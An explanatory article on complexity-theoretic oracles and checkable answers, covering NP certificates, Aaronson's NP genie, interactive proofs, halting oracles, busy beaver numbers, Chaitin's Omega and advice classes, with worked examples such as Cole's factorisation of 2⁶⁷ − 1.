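# Complexity-theoretic oracles as models of superhuman knowledge that can be checked

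## What is an oracle whose answers anyone can check?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts questions by the time, memory and other resources a computer needs to answer them. The theory also studies sources of answers far more powerful than any real computer. The simplest is an oracle, which answers every question of one fixed kind in a single step without explaining how. Someone who consults an oracle must trust its answers unless they come with evidence. Complexity theorists have worked out in some detail which answers can come with evidence that a much weaker party can check. Their results describe what people could safely learn from a source that knows far more than they do.

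In 2018 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson imagined such a source in a blog post, *The NP genie*. His genie can answer a question only by pointing to ordinary evidence. That evidence must make the answer clear to every competent person who examines it, with no further need to trust the genie. If no such evidence exists, the genie gives no answer. Answers can be up to 1,000 characters of plain English, with no special encoding to fit more in.

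Aaronson offered some sample questions. What happened to Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, and where are the remains that would prove it? Where, if anywhere, can we find intact DNA from a non-avian dinosaur? Which physics beyond current theories could experimenters confirm with the technology of 2018, and with what experiments? Each answer would take an enormous search to find but could be checked fairly quickly. For example, nobody can comb a whole ocean floor, but a ship given coordinates can check whether an aircraft is there.

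The requirement that answers be checkable is easy to forget. One reader wanted the genie to name the most important truth that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove. Aaronson replied that such an answer is uncheckable almost by definition, and he later complained that many commenters had ignored the only constraint. His own list is also open to question. It includes the location of the Ark of the Covenant, and another reader asked how anyone who dug up an old chest would establish that it was the Ark.

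### NP, in the human sense and the technical one

Aaronson called this a genie for NP questions, and added that he meant NP "in the human sense". The technical sense starts from a notion of feasible computation called polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question n symbols long. An algorithm whose running time grows like 2ⁿ does not qualify. Aaronson concedes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that an algorithm that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, even though only the second runs in polynomial time. He defends the convention because polynomial time has matched "efficient in practice" often enough for theorists to grow comfortable with it.

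NP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. To put this exactly, let L be the set of inputs for which the right answer is "yes". Then L belongs to NP if there are a polynomial-time algorithm V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

x ∈ L if and only if there is some w, of length at most p(|x|), for which V(x, w) accepts.

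The algorithm V is the verifier, and w is a certificate, also called a witness. The "if and only if" combines two conditions, which Umans presents together in *Lecture 14* of a course on complexity theory. Completeness requires that every true claim has some proof that V accepts. Soundness requires that V rejects every purported proof of a false claim, however clever its author.

In Aaronson's version, "every competent person" takes the place of V, and the 1,000 characters take the place of the bound on w. The match is inexact because V is one fixed procedure, whereas what competent people know changes. Lou Scheffer, a commenter on the post, gave an example. If asked whether a ruler and compass can square the circle, the genie might answer that they cannot, since π is transcendental (it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients) and a ruler and compass construct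 only algebraic numbers. That convinces a mathematician today, but it would probably not have convinced Archimedes, who was certainly competent. So what counts as an NP question in the human sense depends on the date and on what the questioner already knows. People also make mistakes when they check, which V by definition does not.

### One certificate worked through

Take the number 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. The French friar Marin Mersenne listed it in 1644 among numbers that he held to be prime, meaning that nothing divides them except 1 and themselves. The mathematician Édouard Lucas later announced that his calculations indicated the opposite. Lucas had a way to test whether a number is prime, but the test does not produce the factors of a number that fails it. Frank Nelson Cole produced them, in a paper he read to the American Mathematical Society on 31 October 1903:

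2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Finding this was laborious. Cole (1903) reports in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* that he began by searching the first sixteen million whole numbers for a factor, without success. He then used the fact that any product uv of two odd numbers is a difference of two squares, the square of (u + v)/2 minus the square of (u − v)/2. He worked out which remainders (u + v)/2 could leave on division by various small numbers, ruled out the candidates that left any others, and arrived at (u + v)/2 = 381,015,982,504, from which the factors follow. Checking the result takes one long multiplication of a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one, which by the school method means 108 single-digit products and some addition.

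In a well-known story that Eric Temple Bell published in 1951, Cole presented his result without speaking. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one part of the board, multiplied the two factors on another, and sat down to applause. Corry doubts the story in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, because the printed paper is much more elaborate than two calculations on a blackboard, and Bell is the only source for the "three years of Sundays" that Cole supposedly spent on the problem. Still, the two calculations in the story would have been enough to prove to the audience that the factors were correct.

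According to Cole, Lucas announced that 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 were both composite. The second is prime, as Corry notes in his list of Mersenne's errors, but readers could not have known from the announcement alone which claim to believe. Cole gave a pair of factors for 2⁶⁷ − 1, so readers can check his claim by multiplying them and don't have to trust him.

A modern computer finds Cole's factors in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, but the theory is concerned with how the effort grows as the numbers get longer. According to Aaronson, multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while the fastest known way to factor an n-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps. Nobody has proved that factoring can't be done in polynomial time.

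"What are the factors of N?" is a search problem, since it asks for an object, whereas NP as defined above contains only yes/no questions. But an oracle that answers only "yes" or "no" can still lead to the factors. It can be asked "Does N have a factor greater than 1 and no greater than k?" for different values of k, and each reply can halve the range that remains. A factor in the range is a certificate for "yes". The smaller factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 must lie below the square root, about 12.1 billion, so Cole could have found it with 34 questions. Aaronson describes the same trick when he says that his genie might as well call out "hotter" or "colder", as his parents did when he hunted for Hanukkah presents.

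The choice of yes/no question matters, because answers to "Is N prime?" don't help find N's factors in the same way. That question has been known to lie in NP since the mid-1970s, and in 2002 three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur found a polynomial-time algorithm for it, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts. Even with this fast test for primes, there is still no known fast method of finding factors.

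The definition of NP doesn't require certificates for "no" answers. The class coNP consists of the yes/no questions whose "no" answers have certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time. The course notes *Randomized Verification* give an example with graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The question is whether two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A relabelling that makes them match is a certificate for "no", but there is no obvious short certificate for "yes".

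### Knowing, stating and being believed

The word "oracle" combines three things that are separate in practice: knowing an answer, stating it, and being believed. In the textbook model, a machine writes down a question, receives the answer one step later, and treats it as true, because the oracle is correct by definition. An omniscient oracle, which answers every question truthfully whether or not anyone could check, is the extreme case of this assumption.

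If we no longer assume that the source tells the truth, it becomes a prover. A prover may have unlimited computing power, but it may also lie, and it aims to convince the verifier. The verifier is weak by comparison and, as the lecture notes *Arthur Merlin* put it, wants to know the truth. In a 1985 passage that opens the textbook chapter *Interactive proofs*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wrote that it does not matter how long the prover has to compute, as long as the verifier's work is easy.

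The names "Arthur" and "Merlin" come from László Babai. *Arthur-Merlin Games* (Babai and Moran, 1988) describes a King Arthur who recognises Merlin's supernatural intellect but does not trust him. Two years later, Babai told a fable about the pair in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*. Arthur has 150 knights, 150 ladies, and a diagram showing which knights and ladies like each other. He orders Merlin to marry them all to partners they like, and who like them back. Merlin sees at once that this is impossible. To prove this, he starts sending Arthur a diagram of every possible arrangement, with an unsuitable couple marked in each. There are 150! arrangements, a number with 263 digits. Arthur rejects the proof because he could not read it in the lifetime of the universe and cannot be sure that Merlin has included every case.

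Merlin then meets the mathematician Dénes Kőnig and learns to look for a set of k knights who together like only k − 1 ladies. He finds one with k = 79. Arthur only has to read the 11,850 lines for those 79 knights and count the ladies they like. There are 78, so at least one of the knights cannot be paired with a lady he likes, and Arthur accepts that he has asked for the impossible.

Merlin must next seat the knights at the Round Table so that no one sits beside a man he will fight. Again he sees that this is impossible, but this time he finds no short proof. Kőnig's reply to his letter never arrives, and Merlin is imprisoned in a cave.

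Merlin knows the truth throughout, and he never lies. What varies is whether he has anything to show for it. Had Arthur trusted him, a single word would have done for both the marriages and the seating, and the king could have learned whatever Merlin knew. Without trust, Arthur can learn only the part of it that comes with evidence a busy king can check. In his cave Merlin comes to accept that if NP and coNP are different classes, as most theorists believe, there may have been no way to convince Arthur about the seating. (He was thinking of written proofs. Interactive proofs, in which the verifier puts unpredictable questions to the prover, eventually get him out.)

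Aaronson's genie has the same kind of weakness. Anyone can check the evidence it produces, but as one commenter observed, a "no" from the genie comes without a certificate. A genie that was withholding evidence would look exactly the same as one that had none to give. Aaronson counts the genie's failure to produce evidence as valuable information, since it means that there is none to be found, but this inference depends on trusting the genie not to withhold any.

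### The ladder of classes

NP is one rung of a ladder on which each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ polynomial hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊂ decidable ⊂ RE.

A step is strict, written ⊂, if the larger class contains at least one question that the smaller class lacks.

| Class | Yes/no questions in it | Is the step to the next class strict? |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can answer them in polynomial time | Unknown |
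| NP | Their "yes" answers have certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time | Unknown |
| Polynomial hierarchy | They put a fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses before a polynomial-time check | Unknown |
| PSPACE | An algorithm can answer them with polynomial memory and any amount of time | Unknown |
| EXP | An algorithm can answer them in exponential time, 2 to the power of a polynomial in the question's length | Unknown |
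| NEXP | Their "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length, which take exponential time to check | Yes |
| Decidable | Some algorithm always reaches the right answer, with no limit on its time | Yes |
| RE | Some algorithm eventually confirms every "yes" but may run for ever on a "no" | Top of the ladder |

The column of unknowns would be worse without the hierarchy theorems, which show that a large enough increase in running time always makes more questions answerable. These theorems separate P from EXP and NP from NEXP. Because P and EXP differ, at least one of the four steps between them must be strict, though nobody knows which. Babai and Moran remarked in 1988 that no one knew how to separate even P from PSPACE, and no one has done so since.

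Ryan Williams made some progress in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025). He proved that any computation of t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can be redone with memory proportional to about √(t log t), so some problems solvable with memory proportional to n need nearly n² time. Separating P from PSPACE would require showing that some problem solvable with that much memory needs more time than any fixed power of n.

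In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Even if correct, the result does not by itself imply P ≠ NP. Proof-checking software had accepted Anthropic's version, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to the company's documentation, no human mathematician had checked it.

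The top two steps are proven. The hierarchy theorems imply that some decidable questions lie outside NEXP, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. The halting problem is in RE, and its "yes" answers have certificates of a sort, since a complete record of a program's run up to the moment it stops proves that it stops. But no computable formula bounds the length of that record in advance, and a verifier watching a program that is still running cannot tell whether it will ever stop.

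## How does it differ from an omniscient oracle?

Alan Turing introduced oracles in 1939, three years after he showed that no algorithm can decide the halting problem. He imagined a machine connected to a source that solves a problem no machine can solve. He declined to explain how the source worked, except to say that it could not be a machine. Theorists still use the idea in much the same form.

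A halting oracle takes a program and determines whether it ever halts. No computer can do this for every program, but the oracle is still far from omniscient. Someone looking for Flight 370 has no obvious program to ask about, because what a program does depends only on what its author wrote into it. In his post on the NP genie, Aaronson asked which program would get the most useful answer out of a halting oracle and whether the answer could help to cure cancer, but he left both questions open. Choosing a program to ask about is much easier in mathematics.

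### One bit about Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture dates from 1742 and states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. Nobody has proved it or found an exception. A simple program can go through the even numbers from 4 upward, try every pair of smaller primes, and halt if it reaches a number that no pair adds up to. This program halts if and only if the conjecture is false.

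*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Turing machine with only 25 states halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A machine's states are the settings it switches between as it runs, and their number measures the program's length. The proof-checking software Lean has verified the construction. One bit from a halting oracle would therefore settle the conjecture, which has been open for nearly three centuries.

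A sceptic can check the oracle's answer "halts" by running the machine until it stops at a counterexample, but waiting can't confirm the answer "never halts".

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a machine never halts, and that proof is a certificate. A halting oracle can help find such a proof. Consider a program that searches all possible proofs from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. If the oracle replies that this program halts, a proof exists. We can then recover it one symbol at a time by asking further questions, such as whether there is a proof that begins with a particular symbol. Anyone can check the result without trusting the oracle. This is why Aaronson describes a genie for NP in the technical sense as a pared-down version of a halting genie.

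The method fails when "never halts" is true but has no proof. Theorists have built explicit examples, such as the 643-state machine described in Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, which lists the theorems of ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZFC cannot prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency. Someone could therefore learn that ZFC is consistent by trusting the oracle, but not by accepting only proofs from ZFC.

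### How long is "eventually"?

The busy beaver numbers measure how long a sceptic might have to wait for a Turing machine to halt. Among the machines with n states and two symbols that eventually halt when started on a blank tape, BB(n) is the largest number of steps any of them takes.

Anyone who knew BB(n), or any larger number, could decide which n-state machines halt by running each one for that many steps. Any machine still running after that would never halt. Therefore, as Aaronson explains in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, no algorithm can compute BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n.

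The first four values of the busy beaver function, BB, are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can easily confirm. But showing that this number was BB(5) also required a proof that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts, and nobody completed one until 2024.

Blanchard and colleagues belong to the online collaboration that produced the proof, most of whose contributors have no academic affiliation. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, and the proof-checking software Coq has verified it. Algorithms that recognise common patterns of behaviour handled all but 13 of the machines, and each of those 13 needed its own proof. One of them settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

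Before the Coq proof, readers had to take more on trust. Allen Brady published his proof that BB(4) = 107 in 1983. He had checked the last few machines by reading long printouts, and he reported having determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. The Coq proof confirmed his value about forty years later.

With six states the numbers become much harder to imagine. Write 10↑↑k for a tower of k tens, so that 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, the best lower bound comes from a machine that a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025:

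BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10.

To read this, start at the right with a tower of slightly more than eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower, and the value of the second tower is the height of a third. Even the much smaller bound from 2022 has too many digits to write out with one on every atom in the cosmos, as Quanta Magazine (2025) noted. When a journalist asked Aaronson for an intuitive sense of 10↑↑10,000,000, he suggested imagining that many grains of sand. They would fill about 10↑↑10,000,000 copies of the observable universe. (Dividing such a number by the number of grains that fit in one universe makes almost no difference to it.)

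A complete record of such a run would prove that the machine halts, but nobody could store or read it. Researchers instead prove general rules about what a machine does to its tape, which lets them skip enormous numbers of steps. Aaronson reports that mxdys supplied a Coq proof for the bound of 10↑↑10,000,000. So a proof of manageable length can sometimes replace an impossibly long run. But there can't be a computable limit on how long these proofs need to be, because one could then decide whether a machine halts by searching every proof up to the limit.

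On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list of unresolved six-state machines still had 1,303 entries, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. One six-state machine, Antihydra, raises a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never halts, but nobody has proved it. If a halting oracle replied "never halts", mathematicians who trusted it would know the answer but would be no closer to a proof.

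### Seven programs, three questions

Suppose you have seven programs and want to know which of them halt. You could ask a halting oracle about each one, but three questions are enough if you ask how many halt.

For any number k, you can write a program that runs all seven side by side, one step of each in turn, and halts once k of them have halted. Asking whether this new program halts amounts to asking whether at least k of the seven do. The number that halt is somewhere from 0 to 7, which leaves eight possibilities, and each reply can rule out half of them. If the true number is five, the questions go like this:

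1. Do at least four halt? Yes, so the number is 4, 5, 6 or 7.
2. Do at least six halt? No, so it is 4 or 5.
3. Do at least five halt? Yes, so it is 5.

Once we know that exactly five of the seven programs halt, we can run them all until five have stopped. The other two will never halt. In general, n questions are enough to determine which of 2ⁿ − 1 programs halt, so ten questions are enough for 1,023. Richard Beigel, Louise Hay and James Owings discovered this independently in the early 1980s. Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues call sets that allow this saving "verbose", and they identify one key reason for it, which is that each question can depend on the earlier answers.

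The trick works only if the oracle is honest. Anyone can watch five programs stop, but you have only the oracle's count as evidence that the other two never will. If five programs halt and the oracle claims that four do, you would stop watching after the fourth and wrongly conclude that the fifth runs for ever, although you could discover the lie by running the programs for longer. If the oracle claims that six halt, you will wait for ever for the sixth, because you can never rule out that it is about to stop.

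### Omega

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Omega, that does for all programs what the count does for seven. Choose a programming language in which every program is a string of bits and no program is the beginning of another. Then

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|P|) over all programs P that halt,

where |P| is the length of P in bits. If you produced a program by tossing a coin for each bit, Ω would be the probability of getting one that halts.

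Aaronson shows how to use the first n binary digits of Ω to find out which programs of up to n bits halt. The procedure runs all programs side by side and adds 2^(−|P|) to a running total whenever a program P halts. The total climbs towards Ω, and the procedure stops when the total reaches the number formed by the first n digits, which is less than Ω by at most 2⁻ⁿ. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running will never halt, because halting would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and take the total past Ω.

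Aaronson counts (4n + 1)²ⁿ Turing machines with n states, so 333 bits can pick out the Goldbach machine from all those with 25 states. In a language that encodes Turing machines about this efficiently, the first few hundred digits of Ω would settle Goldbach's conjecture, although extracting the answer could take time on the scale of the busy beaver numbers.

The physicist Charles Bennett remarked that anyone who wanted to know Ω in detail would have to accept its digits on faith, like a sacred text. This is because the running total gives only a lower bound on Ω. If someone supplied digits that were too high, you would wait for ever for the total to reach them, just as you would for the sixth program.

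Aaronson gives a more general reason in a footnote. He imagines a wizard who sends a short message that lets you calculate BB(n + 1) from BB(n), and he points out that you would have to trust the wizard. If you could check the message, you could try every possible message until one passed, and so compute the busy beaver numbers without any wizard, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to any source. If its answers come with written evidence of limited length, and the check always finishes, then a sufficiently patient person could find the evidence by trial and error. A source like this can save people an enormous amount of time, but it can't give them checkable answers to questions that no algorithm could answer. (The restriction to written evidence matters: a result called MIP* = RE shows that two provers who share quantum entanglement can convince a fast verifier that a program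 halts.)

### Strings with no shorter description

Chaitin also found that most strings of bits are incompressible, but that this can almost never be proved of a particular string. A string is incompressible if no program shorter than the string prints it. A string of a million zeros is compressible, and a short program that prints it is a certificate of this.

Most strings are close to incompressible because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

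Now take any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem states that there is some number L for which the system cannot prove, of any particular string, that every program that prints it is longer than L bits. The argument is short:

1. Write a program that searches through all the system's proofs until it finds a proof that some string needs more than L bits, and then prints that string.
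2. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits to write down. If L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits.
3. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than L bits would print a string that provably needs more than L bits. The system proves only true statements, so the search never succeeds.

Any incompressible string longer than L bits needs a program of more than L bits, so the system can't prove that the string is incompressible. Only finitely many strings have L bits or fewer, so the system can prove incompressibility for at most finitely many of the infinitely many incompressible strings.

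For ZFC, L is probably not very large. By Aaronson's formula, about 14,600 bits are enough to describe a 643-state machine like the one that searches ZFC for a contradiction, and a program that searches for proofs about strings should be roughly as long. If you toss a coin a million times, you can be more than 99.9% sure that the result can't be shortened by more than 10 bits, even though ZFC almost certainly can't prove it. But you can be this sure because you tossed the coin yourself. If an oracle gives you a million bits and says they are incompressible, it may have generated them with a short program that you'll never find.

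### What a halting oracle cannot answer

Turing showed in 1939 that there are problems that even machines with an oracle cannot decide. The usual proof that no program decides the halting problem supposes that some program H does. Another program, D, could then use H to check whether any program p halts when given its own text as input, and run forever if p halts or halt if p runs forever. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

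The proof still works if every program can consult a halting oracle, so no program with the oracle can decide which programs with the oracle halt. Theorists say that the proof relativises, meaning that it stays valid whatever oracle the programs share.

The Collatz conjecture shows where this limit might matter. You can use a halting oracle to find out whether the sequence starting from 27 reaches 1, since you can write a program that generates the sequence and halts at 1. To test the whole conjecture, you could write a program that queries the oracle about every starting number in turn and halts if the answer is ever "never halts". This program halts if and only if the conjecture is false. But the program uses the oracle, so you can't simply ask the oracle whether it halts.

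A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is an even number that can be checked with a finite calculation, but a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture might take an inordinately long time to verify, as Aaronson pointed out to a commenter. If its sequence kept growing forever, calculating more terms would never prove that it did.

A stronger oracle could decide whether programs that use a halting oracle halt, but the same proof would apply to programs that use the stronger oracle. Aaronson describes an endless series of such oracles, each with its own busy beaver function that outgrows every function computable with the oracles before it. No oracle in the technical sense can answer every question about the machines that consult it.

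### Trusted and checked advice

A source could also write down its help in advance, in one book for each length of question. To answer a yes/no question n symbols long, you open book n and do a polynomial-time calculation. Each book's length is at most polynomial in n, so it usually can't list the answers to all the questions it covers. Theorists call the books' contents advice, and the class of problems you can solve this way P/poly.

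P/poly assumes that the books are correct and puts no limit on how hard they were to write, so it contains undecidable problems. For example, if you number all the Turing machines and write the question "Does machine n halt on a blank tape?" as a row of n ones, there is only one question of each length, so book n needs only one bit. If someone changed that bit, you would have no general way to notice.

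Goldreich and Meir (2014), in *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly*, discuss what happens when readers must be able to check the help they get. They build on work by Lance Fortnow, Rahul Santhanam and Ryan Williams, who defined a class called input-oblivious NP, or ONP. Let L again be the set of questions whose answer is "yes". Then L belongs to ONP if there are a polynomial-time verifier V and a polynomial p such that:

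- for every n, there is a single string w of length p(n) for which V(x, w) accepts every x in L of length n;
- if x is not in L, V(x, w) rejects for every w.

In ordinary NP, each "yes" input can have its own certificate, but here one certificate, the book, has to work for every "yes" input of the same length. A bad book can make you miss a "yes" but can't make you accept a false one. Aaronson had earlier defined a similar class in which the book helps check both "yes" and "no" answers, and he discussed the idea as "untrusted advice".

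Every problem in ONP is also in NP, so ONP excludes the undecidable problems in P/poly. For problems in NP, requiring that books be checked may not reduce what they can answer. Fortnow and his colleagues proved that if trusted books could answer every NP question, then checked books could too. Each checked book would describe a small circuit that finds certificates, rather than one that only gives answers. For the question "Does N have a factor greater than 1 and no greater than k?", the circuit would produce a factor, and you would check it by dividing N by it, since a false factor would leave a remainder.

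Theorists conjecture that trusted books of this size can't answer every NP question. Goldreich and Meir leave open whether each individual NP problem that has trusted books must also have checked ones. The proof relies on finding certificates by asking yes/no questions from the same problem, which is not known to work for every NP problem. When only a few questions of each length have the answer "yes", the book can simply list a certificate for each of those questions.

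Checked advice becomes more powerful if you can question its author before you use it. In Goldreich and Meir's interactive version, the prover hands over a circuit that supposedly answers every question of length n, and then has to convince the verifier that all its answers are right. The verifier sees the actual question only after the prover is no longer available. They proved that this works for exactly those problems in PSPACE that have trusted books.

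## What could be learned from an oracle for NP?

An oracle for NP correctly answers any yes/no question whose "yes" answers have certificates. Anyone can check a "yes" answer by asking a few more questions to obtain its certificate.

### From yes and no to the evidence

Take the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂)(¬x₁ ∨ x₃)(¬x₂ ∨ x₃)(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂).

Each variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false), ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and an assignment of values satisfies the formula if it makes every bracket true. The satisfiability problem, SAT, asks whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. Four questions find one here:

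1. Does any assignment satisfy the formula? Yes.
2. Does any with x₁ = 1? Yes, so keep x₁ = 1.
3. Does any with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1? No, because the last bracket would be false. So x₂ = 0.
4. Does the assignment x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1? Yes.

The result is 1, 0, 1, and anyone can substitute these values and see that all four brackets are true. With n variables, n + 1 questions are enough, whereas trial and error could take 2ⁿ attempts. (This formula is easy even without an oracle, because its brackets contain only two variables each. With three per bracket, nobody knows a polynomial-time method.)

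The final substitution also catches most lies. If the oracle had falsely answered "yes" to the third question, the questioner would have got x₁ = x₂ = 1, which makes the last bracket false. But a false "no" to the first question would leave the questioner with no assignment to check.

SAT matters because Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that every NP question translates, in polynomial time, into a formula that has a satisfying assignment exactly when the answer is "yes". Theorists call NP problems with this property NP-complete. In *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question*, Sipser (1992) credits Richard Karp with showing that many familiar problems are NP-complete. An oracle for any of them can therefore answer every NP question, and the satisfying assignment translates back into a certificate for the original question. If an NP problem is not NP-complete,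 answers to questions from that problem alone may not be enough to find a certificate, because deciding whether one exists may be easier than finding it.

The four questions above had to be asked one at a time. Suppose instead that the questioner must send all questions together, and asks separately whether there is a satisfying assignment with x₁ = 1, one with x₂ = 1 and one with x₃ = 1. All three answers are "yes", but 1, 1, 1 doesn't satisfy the formula, because the answers come from two different assignments, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1.

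Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani got around this by picking a random set of variables and admitting only assignments with an even number of 1s among them. Here, four of the eight possible sets admit exactly one of the two satisfying assignments. (The set containing only x₁ admits 0, 1, 1, for example.) With any of those four, the three answers give that assignment. Valiant and Vazirani proved that for any satisfiable formula with n variables, adding n such conditions one after another has at least a 1/4 chance of leaving exactly one satisfying assignment at some stage. In *On the Complexity of Computing Optimal Solutions*, Chen and Toda repeat this with fresh random conditions inside a single batch of questions. With 3e repetitions, the chance that every attempt fails is below 2⁻ᵉ.

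### How many questions does the best answer take?

On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could add up the distances. Proving that no shorter trip exists took another fourteen months, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

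With an NP oracle, you could find the length of the shortest trip by asking "Is there a trip of at most k units?" and halving the range of possible lengths each time. If you knew only that the shortest trip was no longer than 2²⁰ units, about a million, 20 questions would give its exact length. You could then find the trip itself by fixing one stop after another, with at most 15 questions per stop and fewer than 375,000 in total. Helsgaun already had a trip, so he would have needed to ask only whether there was one of at most 855,596 units.

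The number of questions depends on how many values the best answer could have. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. In a network of 1,000 points, the largest clique has between 1 and 1,000 points, so ten questions determine its size. Four are enough to get within a factor of two, because there are only ten ranges to choose from: 1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on up to 512–1,000. For a network of n points, the number of questions grows like the logarithm of n. Finding the length of the shortest tour can take more questions, because the distances can have many digits. Each extra binary digit doubles the range and adds a question, so the number of questions grows polynomially with the length of the input.

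Chen and Toda report Mark Krentel's proof that if logarithmically many questions were enough to find the length of the shortest tour, then P would equal NP. Theorists had already classed the yes/no versions of both problems as NP-complete, which makes the problems look equally hard, but unless P = NP they differ in how many questions they require. Chang describes later work that treats the number of questions as a measure of complexity in its own right.

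The certificate for an optimal solution usually proves only that the solution is possible, not that it is the best. Helsgaun's tour proves that a length of 855,597 units is possible, but the claim that it is the shortest rests on a "no" answer to the question "Is there a shorter tour?" Allender, Loui and Regan note that the question "Is k exactly the length of the shortest tour?" seems not to belong to NP.

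### Proofs, codes and counts

In March 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that decides whether a given formula of logic has a proof of n symbols. He asked how fast the worst-case number of steps for the best such machine grows with n. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), machines could entirely replace a mathematician's work on yes/no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. A mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

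Aaronson points out that if you allow any fixed power of n in place of n or n², Gödel's question becomes the P versus NP problem. Trying every string of 1,000 bits as a possible proof would take longer than the universe has before it decays into black holes and radiation. Gödel nonetheless thought it "entirely possible" that φ(n) grows slowly, partly because other finite problems had turned out to have similar shortcuts. Almost all complexity theorists now assume it does not. Von Neumann was dying of cancer, and Sipser says nobody knows whether he replied. According to Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, the letter came to light only around 1989.

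An NP oracle could serve as Gödel's machine. It could also supply the proofs, one symbol at a time, as a halting oracle can. If proofs use an alphabet of 100 symbols, seven questions determine each symbol, so a proof of a million symbols takes about seven million questions. Unlike a halting oracle, whose "no" means that no proof of any length exists, an NP oracle can rule out only proofs up to the length given in the question.

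Breaking a code would take far fewer questions. Most modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying large primes seems to be one. Suppose an eavesdropper has a long message in both plain and encrypted form and knows that the key has 256 bits. She can ask the oracle whether a key beginning with 0 encrypts the plain message to the encrypted one. The answer gives her the first bit, and she can find the others the same way, so she has the whole key after 256 questions. She can then check the key by encrypting the message herself.

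Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Axios in *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. An actual oracle would make it breakable in practice too. One system, the one-time pad, would still be secure. Its key is random, as long as the message, and never used twice. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text under some key, so nothing distinguishes the true message from the others.

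An NP oracle would also make some evidence unconvincing. Aaronson called the identity of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, the "greatest verifiable mystery of all", because the proof might be a message decrypted with Satoshi's key. But anyone with an NP oracle could work out the key and pass as Satoshi.

An NP oracle can also be used to estimate how many certificates there are. The method goes back to Larry Stockmeyer's work in the 1980s. It uses random conditions much like those of Valiant and Vazirani, except that a coin toss decides whether the number of 1s must be even or odd. Each condition removes about half of the satisfying assignments. If a formula has a million, about 20 conditions will leave one or none, since 2²⁰ is about a million. You therefore add conditions until the oracle answers that no assignments are left, and estimate the original number roughly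 from how many conditions you needed. Repeating this with fresh conditions makes a badly wrong estimate unlikely.

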